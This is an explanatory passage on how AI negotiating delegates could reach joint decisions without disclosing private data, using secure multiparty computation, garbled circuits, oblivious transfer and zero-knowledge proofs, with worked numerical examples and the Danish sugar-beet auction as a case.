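# How AI delegates could cooperate through cryptography without disclosing private data

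## Why would AI delegates want to decide together without sharing what they know?

An AI delegate is a software agent that negotiates and acts for one person or organisation, its principal. Delegates of different principals can often do better by deciding together than by acting alone. But the best joint decision tends to depend on facts that each principal would rather keep private, such as the most a buyer would pay. Three techniques can help with this problem. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data hidden. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

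Delegates of this kind already exist on a small scale. In *Project Deal*, which the AI company Anthropic ran for one week in December 2025, AI agents represented employees in its San Francisco office as both buyers and sellers in a classified-ads marketplace. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that about seventy people took part and that their agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an invented buyer who hopes to pay $500 for a product but would pay up to $1,000. The buyer's delegate needs to know the $1,000 limit to judge when to walk away, but a seller's delegate that learned it would know how far it could push the price.

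More is at stake when a delegate has authority to sign. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that the agent's offers and acceptances then directly fix the terms of the contract, so the test of a delegate is whether it advances its principal's interests. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) lists privacy leakage as a risk if agents disclose their users' goals or limits too freely. People had the same worry before software bargained for them. When Danish researchers designed an auction for sugar-beet contracts, the farmers did not want their bids to reveal their costs to Danisco, the country's only sugar-beet processor (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, 2018).

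### Ana, Ben and the workshop

Suppose Ana wants to use Ben's workshop. On a scale from 0 to 100, her delegate rates the benefit to her at 70, and Ben's delegate rates the burden on him of lending it at 40. Each delegate knows only its own number.

The economist's word for such private knowledge is a type: everything a party privately knows that bears on the decision. Here each type is a single number, though in a harder negotiation it might include a party's strength or its weak points. A joint policy is a rule that fixes what the delegates will do for every combination of types. A simple one for this case, with v for Ana's value and c for Ben's cost, is:

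- if v is greater than c, Ana gets the workshop and pays the midpoint, (v + c)/2;
- otherwise there is no deal.

If the numbers are 70 and 40, the price is 55. Ana and Ben each gain 15, so they split the full 30 available. Both delegates can know the pricing rule in advance, and only the numbers that go into it are secret.

Erdogan and colleagues tested how agents bargain with and without seeing each other's private numbers, using ten language models in a game much like Ana and Ben's. A buyer and a seller, both copies of the same model and each instructed to maximise its own gain, exchanged up to six messages about a price. In one condition, each agent learned only whether the buyer's value v exceeded the seller's cost c. In another, each saw both exact figures. The researchers scored a deal at price p as 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)², which gives 1 for an even split and falls towards 0 as one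 side takes more of the gain. Failure to agree also scored 0. Ana and Ben's price of 55 would score 1, and a price of 68 about 0.25.

Exact figures lowered Grok 4.7's score from 0.71 to 0.17 and GPT-5.1's from 0.77 to 0.57, but raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.71 to 0.83. In a separate test, three buyers and three sellers submitted prices simultaneously, knowing either how the others ranked or their exact values and costs. Full disclosure cut the gains that Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised from 94.6% of the possible maximum to 64.1%, because buyers offered less than sellers demanded and good trades fell through. In a third game, where agents swapped several kinds of goods, full information raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72.1% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%.

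So openness is not always harmful, and a principal could not easily predict its effect without testing the model in question. Erdogan and colleagues explain the pattern by two uses of the same information. It helps agents find a trade worth making (value discovery), and it helps each of them claim a larger share of the proceeds (value capture). A pair of cautious delegates would want the discovery without the capture. Learning only that a mutually beneficial price exists would partly achieve this, and two parties could in principle establish that fact without showing each other any numbers.

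### Trade or merge

A more drastic option is for the two agents to merge into one. In *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) started with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the expense of getting the people who run a firm to serve its owners.

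Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging might suit them much better. By merging he meant something like building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of the two AIs' utility functions, and giving it all their information and physical assets. The original AIs would have to check the new one only once, during its construction, and would avoid agency costs from then on. Dai thought this check would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

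A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds the results up for each available action, and takes the action with the highest total. To merge two such agents in Dai's sense, one chooses weights a and b and gives the new agent the function

U = a × U(Ana) + b × U(Ben).

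If both utilities in the workshop case are measured in money, a deal at price p gives Ana 70 − p and Ben p − 40. With equal weights of 1, the sum is 30 at any price, so the merged agent would let Ana use the workshop but would be indifferent to the price. With unequal weights, it would push the price as far as it could in favour of the side with the larger weight. The two sides would therefore still haggle, but earlier, when they set the weights.

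All of this requires the private numbers. The merged agent needs both to tell that 70 exceeds 40. Before the merger, each side will want to know how well the other would do alone, since that affects what weight it can insist on. In the simplest version of Dai's check, each AI inspects the new one to confirm that it optimises the agreed function, and so can read the other's goals there. The merger also transfers all other information, including whatever has nothing to do with workshops.

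This may not have mattered much for Dai's AIs, because once they had handed everything to a common successor, there was nobody left to hide anything from. It matters more for delegates, because their principals do not merge. Ana and Ben remain two people who may bargain again next year, and an agent that serves them both now holds both their secrets.

Full merging means replacing several agents with one that receives all their information and assets and pursues a weighted sum of their goals. There are doubts about the weighted sum even when secrecy is not a concern. The economist John Harsanyi's formula for group decisions has this linear form, but *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives it for members who share the same beliefs. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) also found cases where rational AIs would refuse such a merger.

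In a partial merge, which is more modest, the agents bind themselves to a joint decision over a limited domain but otherwise stay separate and keep their other information private. Ana's and Ben's delegates would partially merge if they committed to the midpoint rule for the workshop and to nothing else. Ana's savings and any offer she has from another workshop would stay private, except to the extent that they had already influenced the number 70. This arrangement is meant to reduce two of Dai's costs of trade, missed deals and repeated bargaining. It still needs a person or system to take in both numbers and apply the rule.

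### The ideal third party

The same need comes up in Dai's message. He suggested that minds that cannot build a common successor might instead each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal, with a trusted third party helping to verify that they had done it. But he asked who would be the third party when only two such groups are left.

Cryptographers already had a method for a narrower task than merging, which is computing a joint result from private inputs. In *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) imagined an ideal intermediary, a deity on everybody's side. All parties send it their inputs, and it reliably computes the result and returns the outputs. No party learns more about the others' inputs than it could infer from its own input and the output. Szabo noted that economists who design auctions and exchanges routinely assume such an intermediary. With multiparty computation, the parties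 can in principle replace it with a "virtual computer" that they run jointly. Szabo illustrated this with "blind bargaining", in which Alice submits a bid, Bob submits an asking price, and the machine reveals only whether the bid is higher. A slightly more elaborate program also sets a price, for instance by splitting the difference.

The workshop example fits this description. An ideal third party would receive 70 from Ana's delegate and 40 from Ben's, return "trade at 55" to both, and forget the two numbers.

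Nobody can hire such a party, but cryptographers measure protocols against it. In *Secure Multiparty Computation*, a review of the field, Lindell (2021) calls a protocol secure if an attacker who controls some of the participants can do no more harm in a real run than in an imaginary "ideal" run, where an incorruptible party does the computing. More formally, for every attack on the real protocol there must be an attack on the ideal one with the same effect on what everyone sees and receives. The attacker can do very little in the ideal run, because participants there only choose an input and send it in.

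The alternative is to list what must not happen, but any such list may leave something out. Lindell's example is a sealed auction. Under some encryption schemes, a rival can turn an encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 without reading it. A designer who had required only privacy would have missed this attack, because the original bid stays private. The comparison with the ideal run rules it out, because there the participants send in all their inputs before any information comes back.

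Despite the word "deity", the ideal party does only what the algorithm specifies, as Szabo stressed. It therefore cannot replace a human intermediary who contributes insight, such as a lawyer who advises on how to draft a contract. Ana's and Ben's delegates must still agree on the midpoint rule before anything can run it.

### Four separate questions

A delegate considering such a protocol should ask separately whether the computation is secret, whether the inputs are true, what the output reveals, and whether anyone will carry out the result, because a good answer to one question doesn't settle the others.

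Secrecy depends on how badly the participants may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps every message it receives and tries to work out what it was not meant to learn, sometimes by pooling its records with those of other semi-honest parties. A malicious party departs from the protocol in any way that helps it. In the workshop case, a semi-honest delegate of Ben's would send all the right messages and later search its log for traces of the number 70. A malicious one might send malformed messages designed to make Ana's delegate reveal something, or quit once it had seen the price. Evans and colleagues give a realistic use for protection against semi-honest parties alone, where the participants trust one another to behave but cannot guarantee that no one will break into their stored records in future. It is safer to assume the malicious case when delegates have opposed interests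 and no shared history.

Neither label covers a delegate that follows the protocol correctly but enters a false number. An ideal third party would accept whatever input it received, so a protocol that imitates one perfectly does too. In Lindell's example, two people compare salaries in secret, and nothing stops one of them from entering the largest possible figure and then following the protocol correctly. Ben's delegate could likewise claim a cost of 60 and raise the price from 55 to 65.

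The agreed result can also reveal private data, because a protocol protects only the process of computing it. Lindell observes that if two people securely compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the average and their own. A midpoint price reveals the other side's price in the same way, because it is also an average.

Agreeing on a price doesn't ensure that Ben will let Ana into the workshop. Szabo treated performing a contract as a separate problem from negotiating it, and a harder one. The shared virtual computer can enforce only what happens inside it. For everything outside, he proposed tamper-evident logs and confidential audits, which chosen arbitrators could use to at least check afterwards whether Ben had let Ana in.

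## How can delegates compute a joint decision while keeping their inputs secret?

Ana's and Ben's delegates can replace the ideal third party by exchanging messages that advance the calculation but look random to the recipient. Some protocols for secure multiparty computation (MPC) split each secret number into random pieces and calculate with the pieces. Others use random keys to hide each step of the calculation, or work directly on encrypted numbers.

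### How a designer proves that nothing leaks

A secure protocol has to match the ideal third party, and Evans and colleagues explain how a designer proves that it does. The designer writes a program, called a simulator, that gets only what Ben's delegate would have in the ideal run, namely the input 40 and the output "trade at 55". The simulator must produce a fake record of everything Ben's delegate has at the end of a real run, which is its own number, its random choices and every message it received. If nobody can tell the fake record from the real one, Ben's delegate learned nothing extra from the messages, because it could have made them up itself.

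If a delegate is malicious, it can send any messages it likes and may not have a definite input, so the simulator in the proof must also find an ordinary input that would have had the same effect. Suppose Ben's delegate sends malformed messages and the price comes out at 65. In a secure protocol, this can happen only if the delegate could also have got 65 by following the protocol and claiming a cost of 60.

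"Nobody can tell" usually means that no program can tell the two records apart in a realistic amount of time, except with negligible probability. Designers typically set the encryption's security level at 128 or 256 bits. They also allow for a lucky guess during the protocol itself, often with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

A delegate that negotiates with many others simultaneously should check that its protocol stays secure in that setting, because some protocols are secure when they run alone but fail completely when two copies run at once. A stricter standard, universal composability, requires a protocol to stay secure whatever else is running.

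### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that are useless on their own. The delegates first agree on a modulus, here 1009, and replace the result of each calculation with its remainder after division by 1009.

To share 70, Ana's delegate picks a random number between 0 and 1008, say 612, and works out what it must add to get 70. That is 467, because 612 + 467 = 1079, and 1079 − 1009 = 70. It keeps 612 and sends 467 to Ben's delegate. Ben's delegate splits 40 into 300 and 749, which add up to 1049, and 1049 − 1009 = 40. It sends 300 to Ana's delegate and keeps 749.

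Ben's delegate now holds 467, a share of Ana's number, but learns nothing about the number from it. If Ana's number were 20, the missing share would be 562, and if it were 90, the missing share would be 632. Ana's delegate chose that share at random, so every possible number fits 467 equally well, and more computing power could not narrow down the possibilities.

Each delegate then adds the two shares it holds:

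- Ana's delegate: 612 + 300 = 912
- Ben's delegate: 467 + 749 = 1216, which becomes 207

If they exchange these results and add them, they get 912 + 207 = 1119, which becomes 110 after subtracting 1009. This is the sum of 70 and 40, and half of it is the midpoint price, 55.

With only two parties, the sum reveals as much as the price does. But the delegates don't have to disclose the sum. They can keep 912 and 207 to themselves, use them as shares in the next step of a longer calculation, and reveal only the final answer.

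### Multiplying them

Ana and Ben need multiplication as well as addition because their rule has a condition. "Trade at the midpoint if v exceeds c, otherwise nothing" amounts to multiplying the price by 1 or 0.

Shares do not multiply as easily as they add. If v = v₁ + v₂ and c = c₁ + c₂, then

vc = v₁c₁ + v₁c₂ + v₂c₁ + v₂c₂.

Ana's delegate holds v₁ and c₁, and Ben's holds v₂ and c₂, so neither can work out the two middle terms alone. Evans and colleagues describe a solution that the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1992. Before the calculation starts, the delegates obtain shares of three numbers x, y and z, where x and y are random and z = xy. Neither delegate knows any of the three. Suppose they happen to be 12, 31 and 372. The delegates then proceed as follows:

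1. Each subtracts its share of x from its share of v and announces the result. Together the announcements give d = v − x = 58.
2. They do the same with y and c, which gives e = c − y = 9.
3. Since v = d + x and c = e + y, the product is vc = de + dy + ex + z. Both delegates know d and e, so each can work out its own share of the right-hand side without further messages. (Only one of them adds the term de.)

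With these numbers, the right-hand side is 522 + 1798 + 108 + 372 = 2800, which equals 70 × 40. On the clock with 1009 hours, 2800 becomes 782, so a real system needs a modulus larger than any number that might occur.

Announcing 58 reveals nothing about 70, because the random x masks it. But each triple is safe to use only once. If the delegates masked a second secret with the same x, the difference between the two announcements would equal the difference between the two secrets.

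Producing the triples is the most resource-intensive step, but it does not depend on the inputs, so the delegates could do it before Ana decides what the workshop is worth to her.

### Is 70 at least 40?

Whole numbers are awkward to compare when they are held as shares, because the comparison depends on their digits, which the shares do not expose. Andrew Yao's garbled circuits, which he presented in talks in the 1980s, take the digits as inputs.

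In binary, 70 is 1000110 and 40 is 0101000. To compare them, one can go through the digits from right to left and keep a running answer, where 1 means Ana's number is at least as large as the other. The answer starts at 1. Whenever the two digits differ, it becomes Ana's digit; otherwise it stays the same.

| Value of the digit | Ana's 70 | Ben's 40 | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
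| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last answer is 1, so 70 is at least 40. A circuit is a network of small steps like these, each of which turns a few binary digits into one. Yao's method lets Ben's delegate evaluate the whole circuit without learning any of Ana's digits or the intermediate answers.

Take the step for the smallest digit. Its answer is 0 only if Ana's digit is 0 and Ben's is 1.

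1. Ana's delegate invents two random keys for its own digit, one standing for 0 and one for 1. It also invents two keys for Ben's digit and two for the answer.
2. It writes a table with four rows, one for each combination of digits. Each row contains the key for the correct answer, encrypted with the two keys for that combination. It then shuffles the rows.
3. It sends Ben's delegate the table and the key for Ana's actual digit, 0. The key is a random string, so Ben's delegate cannot tell whether it stands for 0 or 1.
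4. Ben's delegate obtains the key for its own digit, which is also 0. With these two keys it can decrypt exactly one row.
5. The row yields the key for the answer 1, though Ben's delegate doesn't know that this is what the key means. It uses the key to open a row in the table for the next digit.

Each key has a random extra bit attached, and Ben's delegate uses these bits to find which row to try. Tables for the later digits also take the previous answer as an input, so they have eight rows unless the designer breaks them into smaller steps. Ana's delegate supplies a list of what the keys mean only for the final answer. Ben's delegate looks up its last key, reads "yes" and tells Ana's delegate. A longer circuit could also calculate the price and output it only when there is a deal.

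In step 4, Ben's delegate can't ask for the key it wants without revealing its digit. Sending it both keys would let it try out different inputs. With both keys for all seven digits, it could run the comparison for every possible cost and find where the answer changes, which is Ana's 70.

Oblivious transfer solves this by letting a receiver get only one of two items from a sender, without the sender finding out which. In a simple version, Ben's delegate generates a genuine pair of keys, a public one for encrypting and a private one for decrypting. It also picks a random second public key, for which it has no private key. It sends both public keys to Ana's delegate, with the genuine one first if its digit is 0 and second if its digit is 1. Ana's delegate encrypts the item for 0 with the first key and the item for 1 with the second, then sends back both. Ben's delegate can decrypt only the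 item that matches its digit, because it has only one private key. Ana's delegate can't tell which item that is, because the two public keys look alike.

In these simple forms, both protocols assume that the delegates follow the rules. Ben's delegate could cheat by generating two genuine pairs and opening both items. Hardened versions of oblivious transfer guard against this. Ana's delegate could cheat by garbling a different circuit, such as one that outputs Ben's largest digit. To catch this, Ben's delegate can demand many garbled copies, unpack and inspect some at random, and use only the rest.

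Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1987) combined oblivious transfer with secret sharing. The parties hold shares of every bit in the circuit. When two parties need to multiply bits, one prepares an answer for each of the four combinations of shares the other might hold and masks the answers with a random bit. The other then uses oblivious transfer to collect the answer that matches its shares. Unlike Yao's original method, this protocol extends naturally to more than two parties.

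### How many parties may cheat

Together, these researchers showed in the 1980s that parties can securely compute any function that can be written as a circuit of fixed size. The level of protection depends on how many parties cheat and how they do it.

- With Yao's garbled circuits, two parties can compute any such function if both follow the protocol.
- Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson covered any number of parties, including malicious ones. If fewer than half are malicious, the honest parties always get the correct result. If half or more are malicious, the inputs of the honest parties stay private and nobody can pass off a false result on them, but they may get no result at all. These guarantees assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.
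- Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988) needed no such assumption, provided that every pair of parties has a private channel. Their protocol tolerates fewer than half of the parties if these are merely curious, and fewer than a third if they are malicious.

Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* later raised the last limit from a third to a half for parties that can also broadcast messages.

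The limit of a half for curious parties comes from the type of secret sharing that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson used, which Adi Shamir had invented in 1979. To share 70 among three parties, draw a random straight line that has the height 70 at position 0, such as 70 + 200x. The parties receive its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 270, 470 and 670. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and read off the 70, but a single point fits a line through any number. (A real system would again use clock arithmetic.)

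Suppose the three parties also hold shares of 40 from the line 40 + 100x, which are 140, 240 and 340. If each party multiplies its two shares, they get 37,800, 112,800 and 227,800. These points lie on a parabola whose height at position 0 is the product of the two secrets. Three points determine a parabola, and a fixed formula gives its height at 0: 3 × 37,800 − 3 × 112,800 + 227,800 = 2800. Two parties would have too few points. In general, resisting t curious parties who pool their shares requires at least 2t + 1 parties for multiplication. After each multiplication, the parties share their products afresh along new straight lines, because otherwise the curves would become more complicated at every step.

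Ana and Ben have one delegate each, so a single cheater makes up half of the group. The delegates therefore have to rely on mathematical problems being hard to solve, and they have no guarantee that both will get the result.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data while the data stay encrypted. Someone who holds an encrypted 70 and an encrypted 40 can combine them into an encrypted 110 without learning any of the three numbers. In symbols, f(Enc(m)) = Enc(f(m)), which means that applying a function to the encrypted message gives the same result as applying it to the original message and then encrypting. Some efficient schemes allow only certain operations, such as addition. Rivest and colleagues envisaged a scheme for arbitrary functions in 1978, and Craig Gentry proposed the first one in 2009.

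On its own, this technique suits a single owner who wants someone else's computer to process confidential data. With two owners, whoever held the decryption key could read the other's input. Townsend and Zhang (2022), in *Innovative financial designs utilizing homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation*, list the steps by which several parties can hold the key jointly. For Ana and Ben they would look like this:

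1. Each delegate generates its own public and private key.
2. The delegates, or a server, combine the two public keys into a joint public key.
3. Each delegate encrypts its number with the joint key and sends it to the server.
4. The server applies the pricing rule to the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result.
5. Each delegate applies its private key, which undoes only part of the encryption.
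6. The server combines the two partial decryptions into the readable price.

Here the server does almost all of the calculating. In classical MPC the participants divide the work evenly, so one slow machine delays everyone else. But calculating on encrypted numbers takes far more computation.

Townsend and Zhang point out that the parties can decide in advance how many of them must agree before anything is decrypted. A group large enough to decrypt the result could also decrypt the inputs, so for Ana and Ben the number has to be two. Even then, the delegates cannot see what an encrypted value contains. A server operator working with Ben could return Ana's encrypted 70 in place of the price, and Ana's delegate would unwittingly help to decrypt it. The delegate could prevent this by repeating the calculation on the same encrypted inputs and comparing the results, but then using the server would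 not save it any work.

### When one side quits

*Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*

According to a 2021 paper, under certain cryptographic assumptions, even a minority of honest participants can ensure that a dishonest majority can withdraw but cannot make them accept incorrect values. Withdrawing at the right moment can still be advantageous, because in any exchange of messages between two parties, one learns the result first. With the garbled circuit, Ben's delegate does. It could learn that there is a deal at 55, stop responding, blame the network and propose another run with a cost of 60.

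No protocol can rule this out in general. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proved it for two parties who want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. At every point, each party has a default result that it will use if the other stops responding. The two defaults are independent before the first message but must match by the end, so some message must bring them closer together. A cheater can exploit this by working out its own default before sending that message. If it likes the value, it sends the message and then quits. Otherwise, it quits at once.

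If two honest parties would always agree on the coin and the protocol takes r rounds, Cleve's bound implies that some cheater can shift the other party's coin at least 1/(8r + 2) away from fifty-fifty, which is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds. More rounds lower the bound but never bring it to zero. The cheater only has to follow the protocol and choose when to stop, without breaking any encryption. Cleve extended the result to larger groups in which half of the members may cheat.

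Cleve's theorem is about coin tosses, but it also matters for computing prices. If two parties could compute every function fairly, they could toss a fair coin. Each would enter a random bit, and the coin would come up heads if the bits differed. Because the theorem rules out a fair coin toss, it also rules out a general method for fair computation, though two parties can still compute some functions fairly.

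Most protocols against malicious parties meet only a weaker standard, called security with abort. Evans and colleagues define it by changing the ideal third party so that it gives the result to the cheaters first and lets them decide whether the honest parties receive it. The cheaters can base this decision on the result, but not on anything else about the honest parties' inputs.

One way to discourage quitting is to require a deposit. Each delegate could place money with an escrow service and get it back only if it sends its last message before a deadline. Otherwise the money goes to the other side. If seeing the result first is worth at most 20 to Ben, he would lose money by quitting when the deposit is 25. Cleve's theorem still applies, so Ana may still end up without the result, but she would receive Ben's 25. The escrow service must be able to establish who stopped, and a delegate whose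 connection really failed would lose its deposit too. The deposit may also be hard to set, because the value of quitting depends on Ben's private circumstances.

According to Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, designers can study such incentives in a simplified game without the cryptography. In their example, a player seals one of two choices in an envelope and an opponent tries to pick the same one. The player then opens the envelope or destroys it. Destroying it counts as a loss, so the player gains nothing by doing so. In the cryptographic version, an encoded message replaces the envelope. Halpern and colleagues prove that if no player can gain by changing strategy alone in the simple game, then no player with limited computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by doing so in a cryptographic version that properly represents it. For Ana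 and Ben, the simple game would have to include the option of quitting after seeing the price.

### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Two delegates can also add a third participant, since two honest parties out of three form a majority. The designers of the Danish sugar-beet auction chose three parties partly because this allowed very efficient protocols.

Several thousand Danish farmers held contracts to deliver beets to Danisco. When the EU drastically reduced its support for beet production, the contracts needed to move to the farms where growing beets was most profitable. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes the nationwide exchange they built for trading these contracts. Buyers stated how much they would buy at each of 4,000 possible prices, and sellers stated how much they would sell. The system then had to find the price at which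 supply met demand.

Danisco could not act as auctioneer alone, because it might have used the bids against the farmers in later negotiations. But it had to be involved in the auction, since some of the contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed it. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive. So Danisco, the growers' association and the research project acted as auctioneer together, each with one server. A program on each farmer's computer split every bid into shares and encrypted them for the servers.

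The servers only had to add their own shares to total supply and demand at each price. They then compared the two totals at the middle price, using a comparison protocol the team had designed. If demand was greater, the right price had to be higher, and they continued with the upper half of the list. About twelve comparisons were enough for 4,000 prices. The servers could safely reveal the outcome of each comparison, because anyone who knows the final price can work out the outcomes. They also revealed how much each bidder would trade at the final price, but not what the bidder would have done at any other price.

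The computation took place on 14 January 2008. The 1,229 bidders submitted bids comprising about 9 million separate numbers, and production rights for about 25,000 tons were traded. *Efficient and Confidential Reallocation of Contracts* (Bogetoft and Nielsen, 2012) calls it the world's first major application of the technology. About 80% of the farmers who answered an online survey said the confidentiality of their bids was important to them.

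The team's system guaranteed the secrecy of the bids only if the servers followed the protocol, and any two of the three could have pooled their shares and read all the bids. The three organisations did not seriously suspect one another of planning an attack. They wanted to avoid holding the farmers' data and being responsible for any leak. The team also left out protection against bidders who tampered with the bidding program, because it judged the risk too small to justify adding it. Ana's and Ben's delegates could copy the arrangement if they found a third operator that both trusted not to collude with the other side, but they would probably also want protection against malicious parties.

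## How can a delegate prove a claim without showing the evidence?

Secure multiparty computation hides the numbers that delegates enter but doesn't check that they are true, so the other side may want proof. Suppose Ben's delegate will not negotiate with anyone who has less than 50 to spend, and Ana has 90 in the bank. Ana's delegate could show a bank statement, but Ben would then know how far he could push the price. With a zero-knowledge proof, Ana's delegate can convince Ben's that the balance is at least 50 without revealing anything else about it.

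### Three requirements

A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, here Ana's delegate, and a verifier, here Ben's. It needs three properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

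Cryptographers test for zero knowledge with a simulator, as they do in multiparty computation. Here the simulator must fake the record of the exchange without having the evidence. This seems to contradict soundness, because if a perfect record can be written without the evidence, it is unclear why a real exchange should convince anyone. A small example resolves the puzzle, but it needs some arithmetic, which can also be used to make commitments.

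### Commitments

In the game that Halpern and colleagues describe, the encoded message that replaces the envelope is a commitment. It lets the sender fix a value now and reveal it later. It must be hiding, so that the receiver cannot read the value before the sender opens it, and binding, so that the sender cannot change the value.

*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) builds commitments from powers of numbers on a clock. On a clock with 23 hours, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat. The cycle has eleven numbers, so 2 has order 11. Calculating that 2⁷ is 13 is easy. Going back from 13 to the exponent 7 is called finding a discrete logarithm, and it is easy here because the list is short. When the number of hours, called the modulus, has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary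 computer.

To commit to a single binary digit, the delegates need two public base numbers drawn at random, say 2 and 3. The sender picks a secret exponent at random from 0 to 10. It raises 2 to that exponent to commit to a 0, or 3 to commit to a 1, then divides by 23 and sends the remainder. A remainder of 16 could come from 2⁴, which means 0, or from 3⁶ = 729, which means 1. Both digits are equally likely to produce 16, so the receiver learns nothing about which one the sender chose.

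A sender who knew both exponents could open the 16 either way. But it could also use 2⁴ = 3⁶ to work out that 3 = 2⁸, which is a discrete logarithm. With realistic numbers, a sender who can't find discrete logarithms therefore can't cheat. Neither delegate should choose the base numbers alone, because it could pick two whose relation it already knows.

A powerful quantum computer could find discrete logarithms, so its owner could open such a commitment to a different value, but still could not discover what an old commitment had contained. Under the definition that Halpern and colleagues use, binding is perfect, but someone with unlimited computing power could read the contents. A delegate whose secrets must last for decades has reason to prefer perfect hiding.

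### Schnorr's proof of knowledge

The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a protocol in the late 1980s for proving that one knows a secret exponent. Suppose Ana has published the number 13, and her delegate claims to know the secret exponent, 7, that produces 13 from 2. If 13 is a public key registered in Ana's name, knowing the exponent would show that the delegate acts for her.

1. Ana's delegate picks a random number, called a nonce, which it will use only once. It picks 4 and sends 2⁴ = 16.
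2. Ben's delegate replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. Ana's delegate multiplies the challenge by its secret and adds the nonce: 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Exponents repeat after 11, so it subtracts 22 and sends the response 3.
4. Ben's delegate checks whether 2³ equals 16 × 13³. The left side is 8. On the right, 13³ becomes 12, and 16 × 12 = 192, which becomes 8.

The two sides always match for an honest prover, because 2^(4 + 3 × 7) equals 2⁴ × (2⁷)³.

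To see why the proof is sound, suppose the prover could also have answered the challenge 5 after sending the same 16. The correct response would be 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is 6 on an 11-hour clock. The challenge has risen by 2 and the response by 3, so twice the secret must equal 3 on that clock, and the only solution is 7. Anyone who can answer two different challenges can therefore calculate the secret, and a prover who does not know it can be ready for at most one challenge out of eleven. Real systems allow so many challenges that the chance of a lucky guess is negligible. Ana's delegate must also never reuse a nonce, because answering two different challenges with the same nonce would let Ben's delegate calculate the 7.

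Ben's delegate could, however, have written a valid record without any help. It chooses the challenge and the response, say 5 and 9, and then works out which first message fits them. Since 2⁹ becomes 6 and 13⁵ becomes 4, it needs a number that gives 6 when multiplied by 4. That number is 13, because 4 × 13 = 52 and 52 − 46 = 6. The record "13, 5, 9" passes the check, although nobody used the secret to make it.

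In a real run, the nonce and the challenge are both random, so all 121 combinations of challenge and response are equally likely. They are equally likely in a forged record too, if the forger picks the challenge and the response at random. Ben's delegate could therefore have made up anything that a real record contains.

Ben's delegate is convinced because it received the 16 before it chose the 3, which means the prover did not work backwards. The written record doesn't prove this order to anyone else, so Ben could not use it to convince a third person.

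This argument assumes that Ben's delegate chooses its challenge at random. A malicious delegate might calculate the challenge from the first message, and then the simple forgery would no longer imitate the exchange. One remedy is to make Ben's delegate commit to its challenge before the exchange starts.

Delegates often want to send a proof in one message. They can do this with the Fiat–Shamir transform, which computes the challenge by applying a hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure) to the prover's messages. Anyone can then check the proof at any time, so Ben could show it to others. But the prover can also try many first messages until it gets a challenge it has prepared for. With eleven possible challenges, this would take about eleven attempts, which is another reason real systems need a vast number of possible challenges.

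### A balance of at least 50

A bank could write a balance in binary and commit to each digit separately. Suppose Ana's bank makes seven commitments, signs them together with her name and the date, and gives her delegate the secret exponents. The delegate could prove that one digit is 1 by using Schnorr's protocol to show that it knows an exponent that produces the commitment from 3, but this would reveal the digit.

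In 1994, Ronald Cramer and colleagues published a method for proving that at least one of several digits is 1 without revealing which. With two digits, Ana's delegate forges a record for one in advance, using a challenge it chooses, and prepares an honest first message for the other. Ben's delegate then sends a single challenge, and the challenges in the two records must add up to it. Ana's delegate has already fixed one, so it cannot choose the other and needs a real exponent to answer it. Forged and honest records look alike, so Ben's delegate can't tell which digit has the honest record.

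Canetti and colleagues use this method to compare a hidden number with a threshold. In binary, 50 is 0110010. A seven-digit number is at least 50 exactly when all of these statements hold:

- its digit for 64 or its digit for 32 is 1;
- its digit for 64 or its digit for 16 is 1;
- at least one of its digits for 64, 8, 4 and 2 is 1.

Ana's balance of 90 is 1011010 in binary, so her delegate can prove all three. Ben's delegate would have seen the same kind of proof if the balance had been 50 or 127.

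Canetti and colleagues point out that the approach extends to any calculation. The prover also commits to every intermediate digit, such as the digits carried in an addition, and proves that each one follows from the others. The proof grows with the length of the calculation, which is a problem for a program with billions of steps.

### Short proofs for long programs

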